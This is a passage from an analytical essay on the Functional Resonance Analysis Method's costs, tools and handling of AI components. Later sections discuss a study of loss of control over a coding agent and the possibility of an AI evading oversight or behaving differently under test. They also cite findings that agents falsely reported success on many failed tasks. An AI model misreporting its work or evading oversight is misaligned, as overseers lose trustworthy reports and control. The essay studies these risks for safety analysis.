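Real models contain only a tiny fraction of the possible couplings. The averages that Luijcks and colleagues give for each aspect add up to about 32 couplings per diagram, or 1.3% of the 2,530 that 23 functions could have. This is partly because most tasks depend directly on only a few others. A surgeon, for example, needs the result of a blood test but not most of what the laboratory does. Teams also enter only the aspects they consider relevant, so a missing line can mean either that two functions are unconnected or that nobody thought of the connection.

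The analysis is much easier when there are few couplings. If each of the 210 foreground functions in the overtaking model received variable Outputs from just two others, an analyst would have to check 12² = 144 combinations for each function, or 30,240 in total, which is a lot of work but a computer could do it.

This shortcut assumes that all the important effects pass through the couplings. On a busy night, a nurse, a porter and a laboratory technician may all be late, even though no line joins their work in the diagram. An analyst can represent this shared influence as a function that supplies all three, but only if they think of it. In the model of the coding agent, a change in one background function would push all four foreground functions in the same direction.

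Analysts narrow the search further by choosing a few scenarios, and they have little alternative once a model is large. With 14 foreground functions, there are 364 ways to pick three that vary together. A team spending five minutes on each would need about 30 hours. With 210 foreground functions, there are 1,521,520 ways, which would take about 127,000 hours at the same pace.

People tend to choose scenarios that resemble trouble they have seen or can easily imagine. This is sensible for dealing with known problems, but FRAM's special promise is to reveal combinations that nobody expected. Leon and colleagues reviewed the variability of all 59 functions, picked 21 as possible places to measure safety, and discussed two in detail at a seminar. A team that made the same kind of selection to look for resonance could discard three functions that each seem harmless but cause trouble together.

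### Hours of work

The most detailed record of the effort comes from the study of blood-thinning drugs before heart and chest operations. Damen, de Vos and colleagues (2018), in *Preoperative anticoagulation management in everyday clinical practice*, estimated how long each stage took at each of their two hospitals:

| Stage | Hours per hospital |
|---|---|
| Modelling the work as guidelines describe it | 7 |
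| Interviewing staff, including preparation, processing and draft models | 20 |
| Finishing the model of the actual work and analysing its variability | 15 |
| Discussing the model with staff and dealing with their comments | 5 |
| Total | 47 |

The models had 8 main functions in Australia and 10 in the Netherlands. Damen and colleagues consider the workload comparable to that of a root cause analysis, the usual way hospitals investigate incidents. They did not time the two methods side by side, and their total excludes writing the paper. Still, their estimate suggests that a hospital could manage a small FRAM analysis.

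Collecting data for the neurosurgery model, which had 64 functions, took 320 person-hours over about two months, or five person-hours per function. The drug study took 5.9 hours per main function in Australia and 4.7 in the Netherlands, although these figures also include analysis. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, but the time needed to collect data seems to grow roughly in line with the number of functions, far more slowly than the number of combinations.

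Even a long period of data collection can miss functions. Leon and colleagues did 17 months of fieldwork, including 85 hours of observation and interviews with 20 people. When they compared the model with ten detailed incident reports, they found two functions they had left out, one of which was authorising district nurses to give insulin. Other teams save time by studying less of the activity. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* identified 12 main steps in managing blood-thinning drugs around surgery but examined only six as staff carried them out, partly to describe every function in enough detail.

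### Diagrams that people cannot read

Luijcks and colleagues excluded nine of 113 published diagrams (8%) because they could not tell accurately which functions the lines connected. Crossing lines sometimes gave them trouble in the remaining diagrams too. A nurse seeing such a diagram for the first time at a staff meeting would probably find it harder to read than these researchers, who were studying FRAM.

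All five healthcare projects that Sujan and colleagues describe had difficulty with the complexity of their models. The neurosurgery model "soon became overwhelming", and the researchers mostly showed staff simplified extracts from it. Luijcks, Grossmann and van der Laan, in *Freedom in a Frame*, found FRAM useful for research but likewise thought discussions with staff needed a simpler picture. By contrast, clinicians in the drug study, with its 8 and 10 main functions, seemed to understand the method easily.

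One proposal is to limit healthcare diagrams to 20 functions. Luijcks and colleagues found no evidence behind this number, but they think their average of 22.7 functions per diagram roughly supports it. That average shows only how many functions researchers usually draw. Justifying a limit would require testing how well people can follow a chain of couplings in diagrams of different sizes.

Most healthcare studies do not reach the stage where combinations become a problem. Of the 68 in the review, 45 reported on the variability of individual functions, and only 30 on how variations combine. The reviewers suggest that researchers may have lacked time, or that many only wanted to understand a process, for which a diagram may be enough.

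### Whether the method is slow because it is new

Hollnagel replies to complaints that FRAM is slow on the *Strengths & Weaknesses* page of the FRAM website. He calls the slowness only "apparent" and attributes it to the method's newness, since people need more time with any method they are trying for the first time. People used to simple step-by-step methods may find FRAM especially hard.

This was a reasonable reply in FRAM's early years, and better tools have since removed some of the work. Early users drew their hexagons by hand. Hill and Slater say in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that this took so long that it discouraged people from adopting the method, and that the FRAM Model Visualiser changed this. Each new team still has to learn the method, however old it is.

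But FRAM has existed since 2004, and complaints about effort have continued. *Systemic Risk Analysis of Complex Socio-Technical Systems from the Safety-II Perspective* (Mohsendokht, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares methods and still lists "resource-intensive" model development among FRAM's limitations. In the healthcare studies, the size of the model also mattered more than familiarity with the method. The researchers in the drug study had learned FRAM at workshops and worked under experienced supervisors, yet a small analysis took them 47 hours per hospital. The neurosurgery team included Patriarca, one of the most experienced FRAM researchers, and still found the model's 64 functions overwhelming.

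A better test would follow one team through several analyses of similar size and record the hours for each. Experience would probably reduce the time spent drawing the model and arguing about aspects. It would shorten interviews less, because a nurse takes as long to describe a night shift to an experienced analyst as to a new one.

### Whether FRAM is scale invariant

Another possible defence is that FRAM is scale invariant: it works the same way for a single hand movement, a hospital ward or a national health service. Patriarca and colleagues come close to this claim when they write of the method's "fractal nature". A fractal is a shape whose parts resemble the whole, and an analyst can similarly expand one hexagon into a smaller FRAM model.

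The notation works at any scale. In the neurosurgery study, the researchers grouped their 64 functions into 20 broader ones, and those into seven general purposes, using the same symbols throughout. The broadest level has 210 possible couplings instead of 20,160, which makes it much easier to take in.

However, the scale of the model can change the results of the analysis. Staff in that study discussed short briefings between steps such as positioning the patient and inducing anaesthesia, where misunderstandings were relatively common. If a coarser model merged these two steps into "to prepare the patient", the coupling between them would be hidden inside one hexagon. The analyst could still rate the combined Output as late, but could not see from the diagram that the delay arose between the two steps.

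The ratings don't simply add up either. If positioning finishes five minutes early and anaesthesia takes five minutes too long, the combined function may finish on time. An analyst working at the broad level would see no variability, even though the anaesthetist had to adapt to both changes. Calling FRAM scale invariant in a stronger sense would require showing that models at different levels lead to the same conclusions about resonance. Sujan and colleagues report that most analyses stay at one level, which leaves little material for such a comparison.

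### Remedies for reading a large model

The three levels of the neurosurgery model follow the layered framework of Patriarca, Bergström and Di Gravio. A manager can look at the seven purposes and expand only the one that matters for a decision. But the team has to decide which functions belong together and keep the levels consistent whenever it changes one. Sujan and colleagues say that few teams use the framework so far and that more evidence is needed on whether it helps people communicate.

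A matrix avoids crossing lines. The analyst lists all the functions down the side and across the top of a table, and marks a cell when the Output of the row's function feeds the column's function. The mark can show which aspect receives the Output. A program called myFRAM converts Visualiser models into such matrices. An average healthcare diagram would fill only about 32 of 529 cells. The analyst could sort the rows to find the functions that feed the most others. If each mark counts as 1 and each empty cell as 0, multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step routes between every pair of functions.

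A matrix is convenient for a computer, but people can no longer picture the work from it. The overtaking model would need 81,225 cells. An important coupling also looks the same as a trivial one in a matrix unless the analyst adds numbers to distinguish them.

*FRAMalyse* (Grabbe and Du, 2025) presents a free program meant partly to make such "spaghetti models" manageable. The program imports a model from the Visualiser and arranges the functions in a grid by agent and by stage or level of abstraction. When the user selects a function, the program highlights its upstream couplings in orange and its downstream couplings in blue. Filters can hide the rest of the model. This makes it much easier to follow a single function through a large diagram, though the user still has to choose which one to follow.

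### Remedies for analysing combinations

Other tools let a computer follow the variation. An early version of the Visualiser had a tracer that showed variability as coloured bars and passed it along every potential coupling. Hill and Slater call its results simplistic because the tracer could not identify which couplings would be active in a particular scenario. They therefore let users attach their own data and equations, called metadata, to each function. The program can then pass values from function to function as it steps through a scenario, so nobody has to trace the lines by hand, but somebody has to supply the data and rules for every function in the calculation.

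Monte Carlo simulation handles uncertainty by repeating such a calculation many times with random values. In a typical version, the program randomly draws a rating for each function, such as "late" in 20% of runs. It turns the rating into a score, then raises or lowers that score depending on whether the receiving function amplifies or damps the variation. After thousands of runs, it counts how often each coupling's score exceeded a threshold.

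The neurosurgery researchers used simulation to rank their couplings by estimated probability of resonance and number of downstream connections. The couplings that scored highest on both involved communication. The ranking gave the staff a short list to discuss instead of a diagram with 64 functions. The surgical team then agreed on four pauses to coordinate, including one before entering the operating room and one before starting the surgery.

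FRAMalyse offers a similar simulation. It lists chains of three functions, marks in red those that exceed the threshold too often, and reports the longest critical paths. It then charts every function by how much it varies and how strongly it interacts with the rest of the system.

Simulation finds common combinations much more reliably than rare ones. A combination that occurs once in a million cases has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs, so the program would almost certainly miss it. The result also depends on whether the program draws each function's rating separately. If three functions are each late on 10% of shifts for unrelated reasons, all three will be late together on 0.1% of shifts. If they are late because the same shifts are understaffed, all three will be late together on 10% of shifts, a hundred times as often. A simulation that leaves out the shared cause would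 greatly underestimate how often the coincidences FRAM is meant to find occur.

### Numbers that analysts supply

Much of a simulation's ranking rests on opinions, although it looks more objective than a team's opinion. The neurosurgery simulation used the answers of 15 staff. If 3 of them say that an Output is usually late, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/15), or about 10 percentage points, even if the 15 are a random sample of the people who do the work. With 10,000 simulation runs, the random error of the calculation would be only 0.4 percentage points. More runs would reduce only this second error, so the result would look more precise without resting on any more evidence.

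In FRAMalyse, the user sets the frequency and score of each rating, the effect of each coupling, the weights and the thresholds. The choice of scores can change which problem ranks as bigger. In an invented example, one Output is late 30% of the time and another fails to arrive 10% of the time, and both are otherwise on time. If "on time" scores 1, "late" 3 and "not at all" 5, their averages are 1.6 and 1.4, so the late Output ranks as the bigger problem. If the user raises the score for "not at all" to 10, the second average becomes 1.9 and the ranking reverses, although the work has not changed.

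Users of other tools each build their own evaluations and charts, so Grabbe and Du hope their program will make results more comparable. It does standardise the calculations and charts, but two teams could still enter different scores for the same diagram and reach different priorities. Each team would therefore need to publish its settings and show whether reasonable changes to them alter the ranking.

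Simplifying the ratings also involves judgement. Mohsendokht and colleagues combine FRAM with a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each factor's state depends on the states of the factors that influence it. They rate timing and precision on four-point scales, then group the 16 combinations into four levels, from stable to highly variable. For four functions, this cuts the number of joint states from 65,536 to 256.

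The simplification discards information that FRAM would normally keep. An Output that is accurate but delayed gets the same level as one that is satisfactory and on time, even though a downstream function may tolerate imprecision but not delay. An accurate Output that arrives too early counts as stable, yet in a seaport, the setting of the case study, containers that reach a yard before there is room for them could cause trouble.

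Mohsendokht and colleagues also asked a panel of experts to merge overlapping influences and limit each to two or three states to keep the network manageable. They checked that worse conditions led to higher risk in the model, and revised or dropped influences that had little effect. This check can catch an inconsistent network, but another panel could choose different influences and build a network that also passes. Numbers make it easier to test how much such choices matter, if researchers vary the choices and report the results.

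### Using language models to draft FRAM models

The Visualiser stores its diagrams as structured text, so a language model can turn a written description of work directly into a diagram. Researchers have begun to test how good the results are. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, interactively prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later Gemini) to work through example analyses.

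*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on a harder task, carrying out FRAM and STPA analyses on their own. Both programs' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers and followed the prompt better. The comparison does not give an accuracy rate, such as the share of couplings each program got right. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the weaknesses may be smaller now.

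*Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) uses a language model specialised in the subject to generate a FRAM model, then converts it into a Bayesian network to calculate risk. The paper aims to rely less on subjective information and validates its method on recent battery accidents. But functions and couplings still have to be selected, and which ones a language model selects depends on its training texts and the prompt. Matching known accidents is also a limited test, especially if the training texts described them. A stricter test would compare the generated FRAM models with ones built by people who had observed the work, and count the missing and invented couplings.

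In the drug study, modelling the guidelines took 7 of the 47 hours, so a language model that did this instantly would save about 15% of the time. It could save more by summarising interviews or preparing the later diagrams, but researchers would still have to talk to staff and check the result with them.

A draft based on documents alone could also get the most important facts wrong. The guidelines in that study gave anaesthetists the central role in deciding what to do about a patient's drugs. At both hospitals, surgical staff were responsible instead, and nurses, junior doctors or physician assistants often decided when the surgeons had not. The researchers learned about this and the staff's personal checklists through interviews.

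## Opaque AI components

A language model can also be part of the work that a FRAM analyst studies, such as when a hospital uses one to draft discharge letters or a software company uses one to write code. The model is opaque because nobody can fully explain how it turned a particular request into a particular answer, even with complete access to the software. The analyst still has to decide whether its function is steady and how to rate its Output.

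### The default assumption about technology

Hollnagel treats technology as stable by default because engineers design it to be predictable and reliable. He assumes that any potential variability in it will not become actual under normal operating conditions, but that potential variability in people and organisations will, unless working conditions are ideal. An analyst who applied these defaults to the discharge letters would treat the AI that wrote a letter as stable and the doctor who checks it as variable. The analyst could then make the AI a background function, where the FRAM model stops.

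Hollnagel allows for exceptions when a technology's inner workings are so complicated that nobody really knows how it functions, which he says is clearly the case for software. Taken literally, this exception covers almost every computer in a hospital, including many that behave the same way every day. Few people could explain how a pocket calculator works, yet it always gives the same answer to the same sum. Opacity is therefore a reason to look for variability, but it does not show that there is any.

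### A FRAM model of a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies FRAM, STPA and a third method to an AI agent that writes and runs code inside a company developing advanced AI. It examines how the company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It uses FRAM to investigate whether this could happen through ordinary variation, with every safeguard working as designed.

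The four foreground functions are developing software with the agent's help, generating and running the code, integrating the code into the company's systems, and monitoring the agent. The two background functions are providing computing infrastructure and setting policies and permissions.

The researchers had to override FRAM's default for technology. They describe the agent's Output as varying as quickly and widely as a person's, but the agent works at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human. A smaller change might be enough, because Hollnagel says he distinguishes human, organisational and technological functions mainly for practical reasons. An analyst could keep the method as it is and rate an AI's Output on evidence instead of by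 type.

Overriding the default, which leaves the agent in the background as a steady source of code, changed the findings. In one pattern, the agent submits its code with an explanation, and a human reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm the agent's stated intent instead of judging the code independently. In another, the agent consults its own accepted code in later tasks, so any systematic bias could spread into the tests meant to catch it. An analyst who had kept the default would have had little reason to trace either pattern.

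The researchers acknowledge that their study does not establish that these patterns occur in practice. They worked from public documents and did not observe anyone at work, so their FRAM model shows work-as-imagined. They kept the model abstract to keep it tractable, and left out aspects they did not expect to affect the results. They expect other analysts would build different models from the same sources. They used a language model to help find couplings and to suggest candidate patterns, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered. Most of these limits have little to do with opacity, because they would also arise in using public documents to model a company whose programmers were all human.

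### How long a function stays steady

One of the study's main findings depends on variation in the policy function, which the researchers had labelled background because they assumed that policies and permissions stay the same during a single coding task. But over weeks and months, people make small changes that are each reasonable, such as granting exceptions. Because the policies affect all four foreground functions, these changes can weaken several safeguards at once. The researchers therefore treated the policy function as foreground for this one pattern.

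Hollnagel's handbook allows this, because what counts as steady depends on how long the activity lasts. A background label therefore needs a time span, such as "steady for one coding task", before anyone can check it. Without one, "steady" could be true or false of the same policy.

The change of label also leaves the FRAM model unfinished, because the policy function in the published specification still has only Outputs. The researchers attribute the drift to pressure for productivity, fatigue from repeated alerts and growing trust in the agent, but the diagram contains no functions that supply these influences. Because it shows only what the drift affects, it gives the company little help in deciding where to intervene.

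An AI component's Output can vary even over short periods. The component can give two different answers to the same request a minute apart, even if its developer has left it unchanged for months. FRAM's stop rule concerns the steadiness of the Output, so the lack of changes to the component is not enough to justify treating it as a background function and stopping the analysis there.

### Why opacity may matter less to FRAM

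FRAM has an advantage over methods that require knowledge of how a component works, because an analyst rates only a function's Output. Hill and Slater, in *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, call functions "agent agnostic", meaning that the description does not depend on who or what performs them. They also mention "black box" AI as one reason engineers need better ways to model whole systems.

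Hollnagel developed FRAM largely to describe the work of people, who are opaque too. Nobody can trace how a nurse's brain turns a patient's appearance into a decision to call the doctor. An analyst can still record when the nurse calls, how much of the nurse's report the doctor can use, and what happens next. If this is acceptable for nurses, it is hard to see why an analyst should need a full explanation of an AI's internals before including it.

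But an analyst can also interview the nurse, who can describe what prompts a call and which written rules nobody follows. These accounts may be incomplete, but colleagues can correct them. An AI agent can answer the same questions fluently, but its answers may not be a reliable guide to what it does.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler kind of self-report. They regraded agents' saved work and compared the results with the agents' final messages. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reported success on 47% of the tasks it failed, and the newer Opus 5.5 on 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 63% of its failures, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol on 31%. The false reports were not necessarily deliberate. But if agents so often report success on tasks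 they failed, an analyst should not rely on their accounts of how they adapt to missing information.

Logs can replace part of the interview. An agent's log may list every command it ran, which is more than a nurse could remember after a shift. But logs record actions better than reasons, so the analyst may learn that the agent skipped a check but not when it will skip one again. The analyst can run the agent again to find out.

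### How much language-model agents vary

A language model usually produces text by choosing each next piece at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely piece, but small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the result.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, using 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature. Within each combination, the best run solved between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different ways of solving the problem.

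Total scores can stay steady between runs while individual results change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent had an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers had deliberately chosen a mid-range model that they expected to vary. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether language models can operate particle physics software, found more stability across ten models.

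The table gives the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one pass and one failure over five runs under the same settings. For Bjarnason and colleagues, this is calculated as the share of tasks solved at least once minus the share solved in all five attempts. For example, one of their agents solved 76.2% of tasks at least once and 49.1% every time, a difference of 27.1 points.

| Study | What ran | Tasks with mixed results |
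|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Two coding agents, 500 tasks | 27% and 37% |
| *AgentLens* | One coding agent, 32 scenarios | 50% |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Ten models, 28 tasks | 17.5% overall |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Five recent agents, 66 terminal tasks | 27% to 42% |

These results are far from what FRAM's default would lead an analyst to expect, and they differ too much to apply one study's figure to another job. More capable models are also not necessarily more consistent. In the terminal tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 on its first run and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 19, but both had mixed results on 28. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years and found only small gains in reliability, despite much larger gains in accuracy.

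The variation between repeated runs can also be larger than the differences between products. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent software and language model 52 times each on the same job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on the accuracy measure, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by 0.0095. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run businesses in a simulated marketplace, 35% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same model.

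### From test scores to Outputs

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what a FRAM analyst needs to know. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 clinical tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders that the agents tried to place. With the larger of two models and a moderately high temperature, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and the set of orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others, and in 28 it changed a clinical detail such as a dose or a coded value.

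In 22 of the 43 tasks, the test still gave the same failing verdict every time. A FRAM analyst would need to distinguish these failures, because the pharmacist can question an order that arrives with an unsuitable dose but may never know that anything is wrong if the order is missing and there is no Output. Bellibatlu and colleagues used small, compressed models and say their rates do not generalise, but the difference between a score and an Output also applies to larger models.

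The analyst must also find out where the variation comes from. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan. In FRAM, an ambiguous instruction is an imprecise Output of the function that supplies it. A hospital whose staff write vague requests might get more consistent letters by changing the request form rather than the AI.

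Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in different orders. An ordinary flow chart would have to show one order as standard. FRAM suits this common kind of variation well because it leaves the order to the instantiation, so an analyst can represent the different sequences without redrawing the model.

### What 300 runs can establish

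It is much easier to test an AI repeatedly than a person. A nurse who assessed the same patient 300 times would get tired and remember her earlier answers. An AI can start each run without memory of the others.

Suppose an AI produces an imprecise Output at a true rate *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. An analyst who sees none in 300 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. With five runs, the same calculation only puts the rate below about 45%, so the five repeats common in these studies can reveal frequent variation but cannot rule out rare errors.

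Fifty runs are too few for many purposes. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data. Two pairings broke none in 52 runs each, but by the same calculation their true rates could be as high as 5.6%. The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have rated some of the least acceptable Outputs as the best. The test result therefore depends on defining "imprecise" by what the downstream function needs.

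Checking the Outputs may take more work than producing them. A program can test code automatically, but a doctor may have to read each discharge letter. At five minutes per letter, checking 300 would take 25 hours.

### When repeated runs mislead

The 1% limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. Suppose an AI always makes a mistake for the 2% of patients who take an unusual combination of drugs. If the hospital drafts 300 letters for one ordinary patient, it will never see the mistake. If it drafts one letter for each of 300 randomly chosen patients, the chance of missing every affected patient is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Estimating how often the AI will fail in a population therefore requires sampling many patients, because repeating one case measures only the AI's randomness in that case.

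Even a good sample becomes less useful when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning and found that some models were much more sensitive to this than others. In the flight-delay study, the agents had worked with data from 2005 and 2006, and on 2007 flights their programs kept only about a third of the improvement they had shown on 2006 flights. A hospital that tested an AI on summer admissions would need new evidence before relying on the result in winter.

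The runs may also be less independent than they appear. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a provider can change the software, the load or the routing behind a hosted model at any time. Runs that a hospital does in a single afternoon may share conditions that will not last. Sediqin and colleagues tested one configuration in two campaigns on another set of tasks. The results changed category for 25% of 87 tasks in one campaign and for 46% of 50 tasks drawn from those 87 in the other. Sediqin and colleagues treat this as a warning that five runs give only a rough estimate.

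Errors shared by copies of one model are a different problem. Suppose that, in separate tests, one copy writes a wrong dose in 1% of letters and a second copy, used as a checker, misses 1% of wrong doses. If their errors are independent, about one letter in 10,000 will leave with a wrong dose. If the checker overlooks exactly the mistakes that the writer makes, the figure is one in 100. Both tests could look good in either case. The hospital would have to test the checker on mistakes that the writer had made, and could compare the checker with a different model or a person. The coding-agent study raises the possibility of shared blind spots but does not measure them.

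If an AI behaved differently under test, more trial runs would not reveal how it behaves at work. It could produce 300 careful Outputs in a trial and less careful ones at work, and 3,000 trial runs would only make the misleading result look more certain. FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. The coding-agent study acknowledges that an agent adapting strategically to avoid oversight would break this assumption. Observation can change how people work too, but an interviewer can ask colleagues what normally happens. A hospital using an AI would need to check samples of the AI's real work, because a FRAM model would not show whether the AI was behaving strategically.

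### How opacity affects the four criticisms

The criticism of FRAM's stopping rule is more serious when an AI component is opaque. FRAM's default assumption that technology is stable encourages the analyst to stop at a component whose variation may matter a great deal, and nobody can inspect its inner workings to correct the mistake. However, the analyst can run the component repeatedly to see how its Output varies, which is not possible for most human functions. An analyst could then write that an AI was a background function for a specified kind of request, over a stated period, because 300 varied cases had produced no imprecise Output. A reviewer could check that claim, but not a bare statement that technology is stable.

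The criticism about subjectivity carries somewhat less weight for ratings of variability, because two analysts with the same 300 Outputs and the same definition of "imprecise" can count the errors and should get nearly the same answer. Opacity makes little difference to their choice of functions and couplings. They could still disagree about whether to include the people who write the AI's instructions, and running the AI more times would not resolve that disagreement.

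When a component is an AI, expert approval is a weaker way to validate a FRAM model, but experiments are easier. Expert approval is weaker because no colleague does the AI's work in the way that one nurse does another's, and the AI's own account is unreliable. In an experiment, a team could give the AI clear and vague versions of the same requests, run each version hundreds of times, and see whether the Output varied as the FRAM model predicted. It could also repeat the undisturbed condition as often as necessary, which the driving-simulator researchers could not reasonably ask of their drivers. On balance, the validation criticism has less weight for couplings into and out of the AI, provided that the test resembles the real work, but it has as much weight as before for resonance that also involves doctors, managers and patients.

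Opacity alone does not change the weight of the criticism about scale. An AI can occupy a single hexagon in the diagram, as a person can, however many parameters it has. If two upstream Outputs each have FRAM's 12 possible ratings, testing each of the 144 combinations 300 times would take 43,200 runs. That may be practical where a program can check the results, but if each run produces a letter that a doctor must spend five minutes checking, the checking would take 3,600 hours. When copies of one model perform several functions, the analyst also has to include that shared influence in the diagram.

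## AI components that change often

When a hospital tests an AI on 300 discharge letters, the results apply to the version that wrote them. If the hospital moves to a newer version, it has to measure again how the AI's Output varies, and its FRAM analysis may also be wrong about the people who work with that Output. How long an analysis stays accurate depends on how often the AI changes and how much of the surrounding work changes with it.

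### The pace of replacement

Developers release new versions much faster than they withdraw old ones. Anthropic's retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, lists eight versions of Opus, from Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, or about one every 2.3 months. OpenAI's Sol models changed even faster. OpenAI's *Changelog* records GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A third-party tracker, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, adds GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

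Customers can usually keep an old version for a year or more. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its identifier, and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 to shut down in December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 get only three under its published schedule. A hospital that keeps each version as long as possible may therefore have to switch only about once a year, while one that always wants the newest version gets a new component every couple of months.

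AI components can change even when the customer has not chosen a new version. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new model in June, August and October 2026. Behaviour can also change under a name that always refers to the same model. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded their image understanding, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

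In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each service gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at a constant rate, about 19% of services would change at least once during a three-month analysis (1 − e^(−0.86 × 0.25)).

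Services varied widely around that average. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The method also reacts to new hardware or software, so a detected change does not show whether the answers got worse, and none of the providers that the researchers contacted gave details. Nor does the method work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which does not return the probabilities it needs. A hospital with enough equipment and staff could avoid both silent changes and forced retirement by running its own copy of an open-weight model.

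### How behaviour shifts between versions

A newer version of a model can do better overall and still fail on cases its predecessor got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading, from 0 to 3, how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared their grades with human grades.

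With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from about 58% to 37%. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of grades went from right to wrong. They describe this as a share of the old version's correct grades, but it matches their accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. The new version therefore got wrong nearly half of the grades the old one had right, while about 7% of all grades went from wrong to right. With a second set of instructions, a detailed rubric, the same update slightly raised accuracy, but 11.5% of grades still went from right to wrong.

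Small updates can introduce far fewer errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong under the first set of instructions. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers repeated the Gemini runs and found the totals very stable, but did not report how many individual grades changed.

If a hospital could predict which letters a new version would get wrong, it could recheck only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a warning sign in updates of small open-weight models and found none that worked best on every kind of task. The new version's own confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions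 gave to the same text helped more often. Providers of hosted models often withhold the data this requires, so a hospital could not count on being able to recheck only the riskiest letters.

When a model is updated, the kind of errors it makes can change as well as the number. Yu and colleagues had a Gemini model classify the new mistakes of successive Gemini versions, and under the first set of instructions it classified 31% of them as fixing on a single detail. A doctor who has learned to look for doses the old version left out may not notice that the new one gives too much space to one symptom. In FRAM terms, the AI's Output might keep the same rating even though the doctor has to adjust differently.

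### Change control and the stop rule

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that organisations version, test and explicitly adopt each change to a conventional software component, whereas a hosted language model can change without a new version number or address. As evidence, it cites a test in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and says the version had not changed. Chauvin and colleagues say the test explicitly compared different versions. The example therefore supports testing before switching versions more strongly than it supports the claim that a model can change under the same version number.

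Changing a model can have more serious consequences in products that need a regulator's approval. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that such a change can undermine the assumption that a product still performs as validated. If the product's behaviour shifts significantly, its maker may have to reassess it or notify the regulator.

Change control helps explain why FRAM's default assumption that technology is steady works for conventional equipment. If nobody may alter an infusion pump without testing and approval, an analyst can reasonably treat it as steady between approved changes. For a hosted AI, a background label depends on the version as well as the time span. An analyst could write "steady for routine discharge letters with GPT-6.1 Sol", but the label would no longer apply once the hospital switched from that version.

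Frequent replacement of AI components adds to the criticism of the stopping rule, though the remedy is simple. Version numbers make these changes easier for the analyst to notice than changes in a nurse's habits, which are not announced. They are less helpful when the provider changes the model but keeps the same name.

### The cost of keeping up

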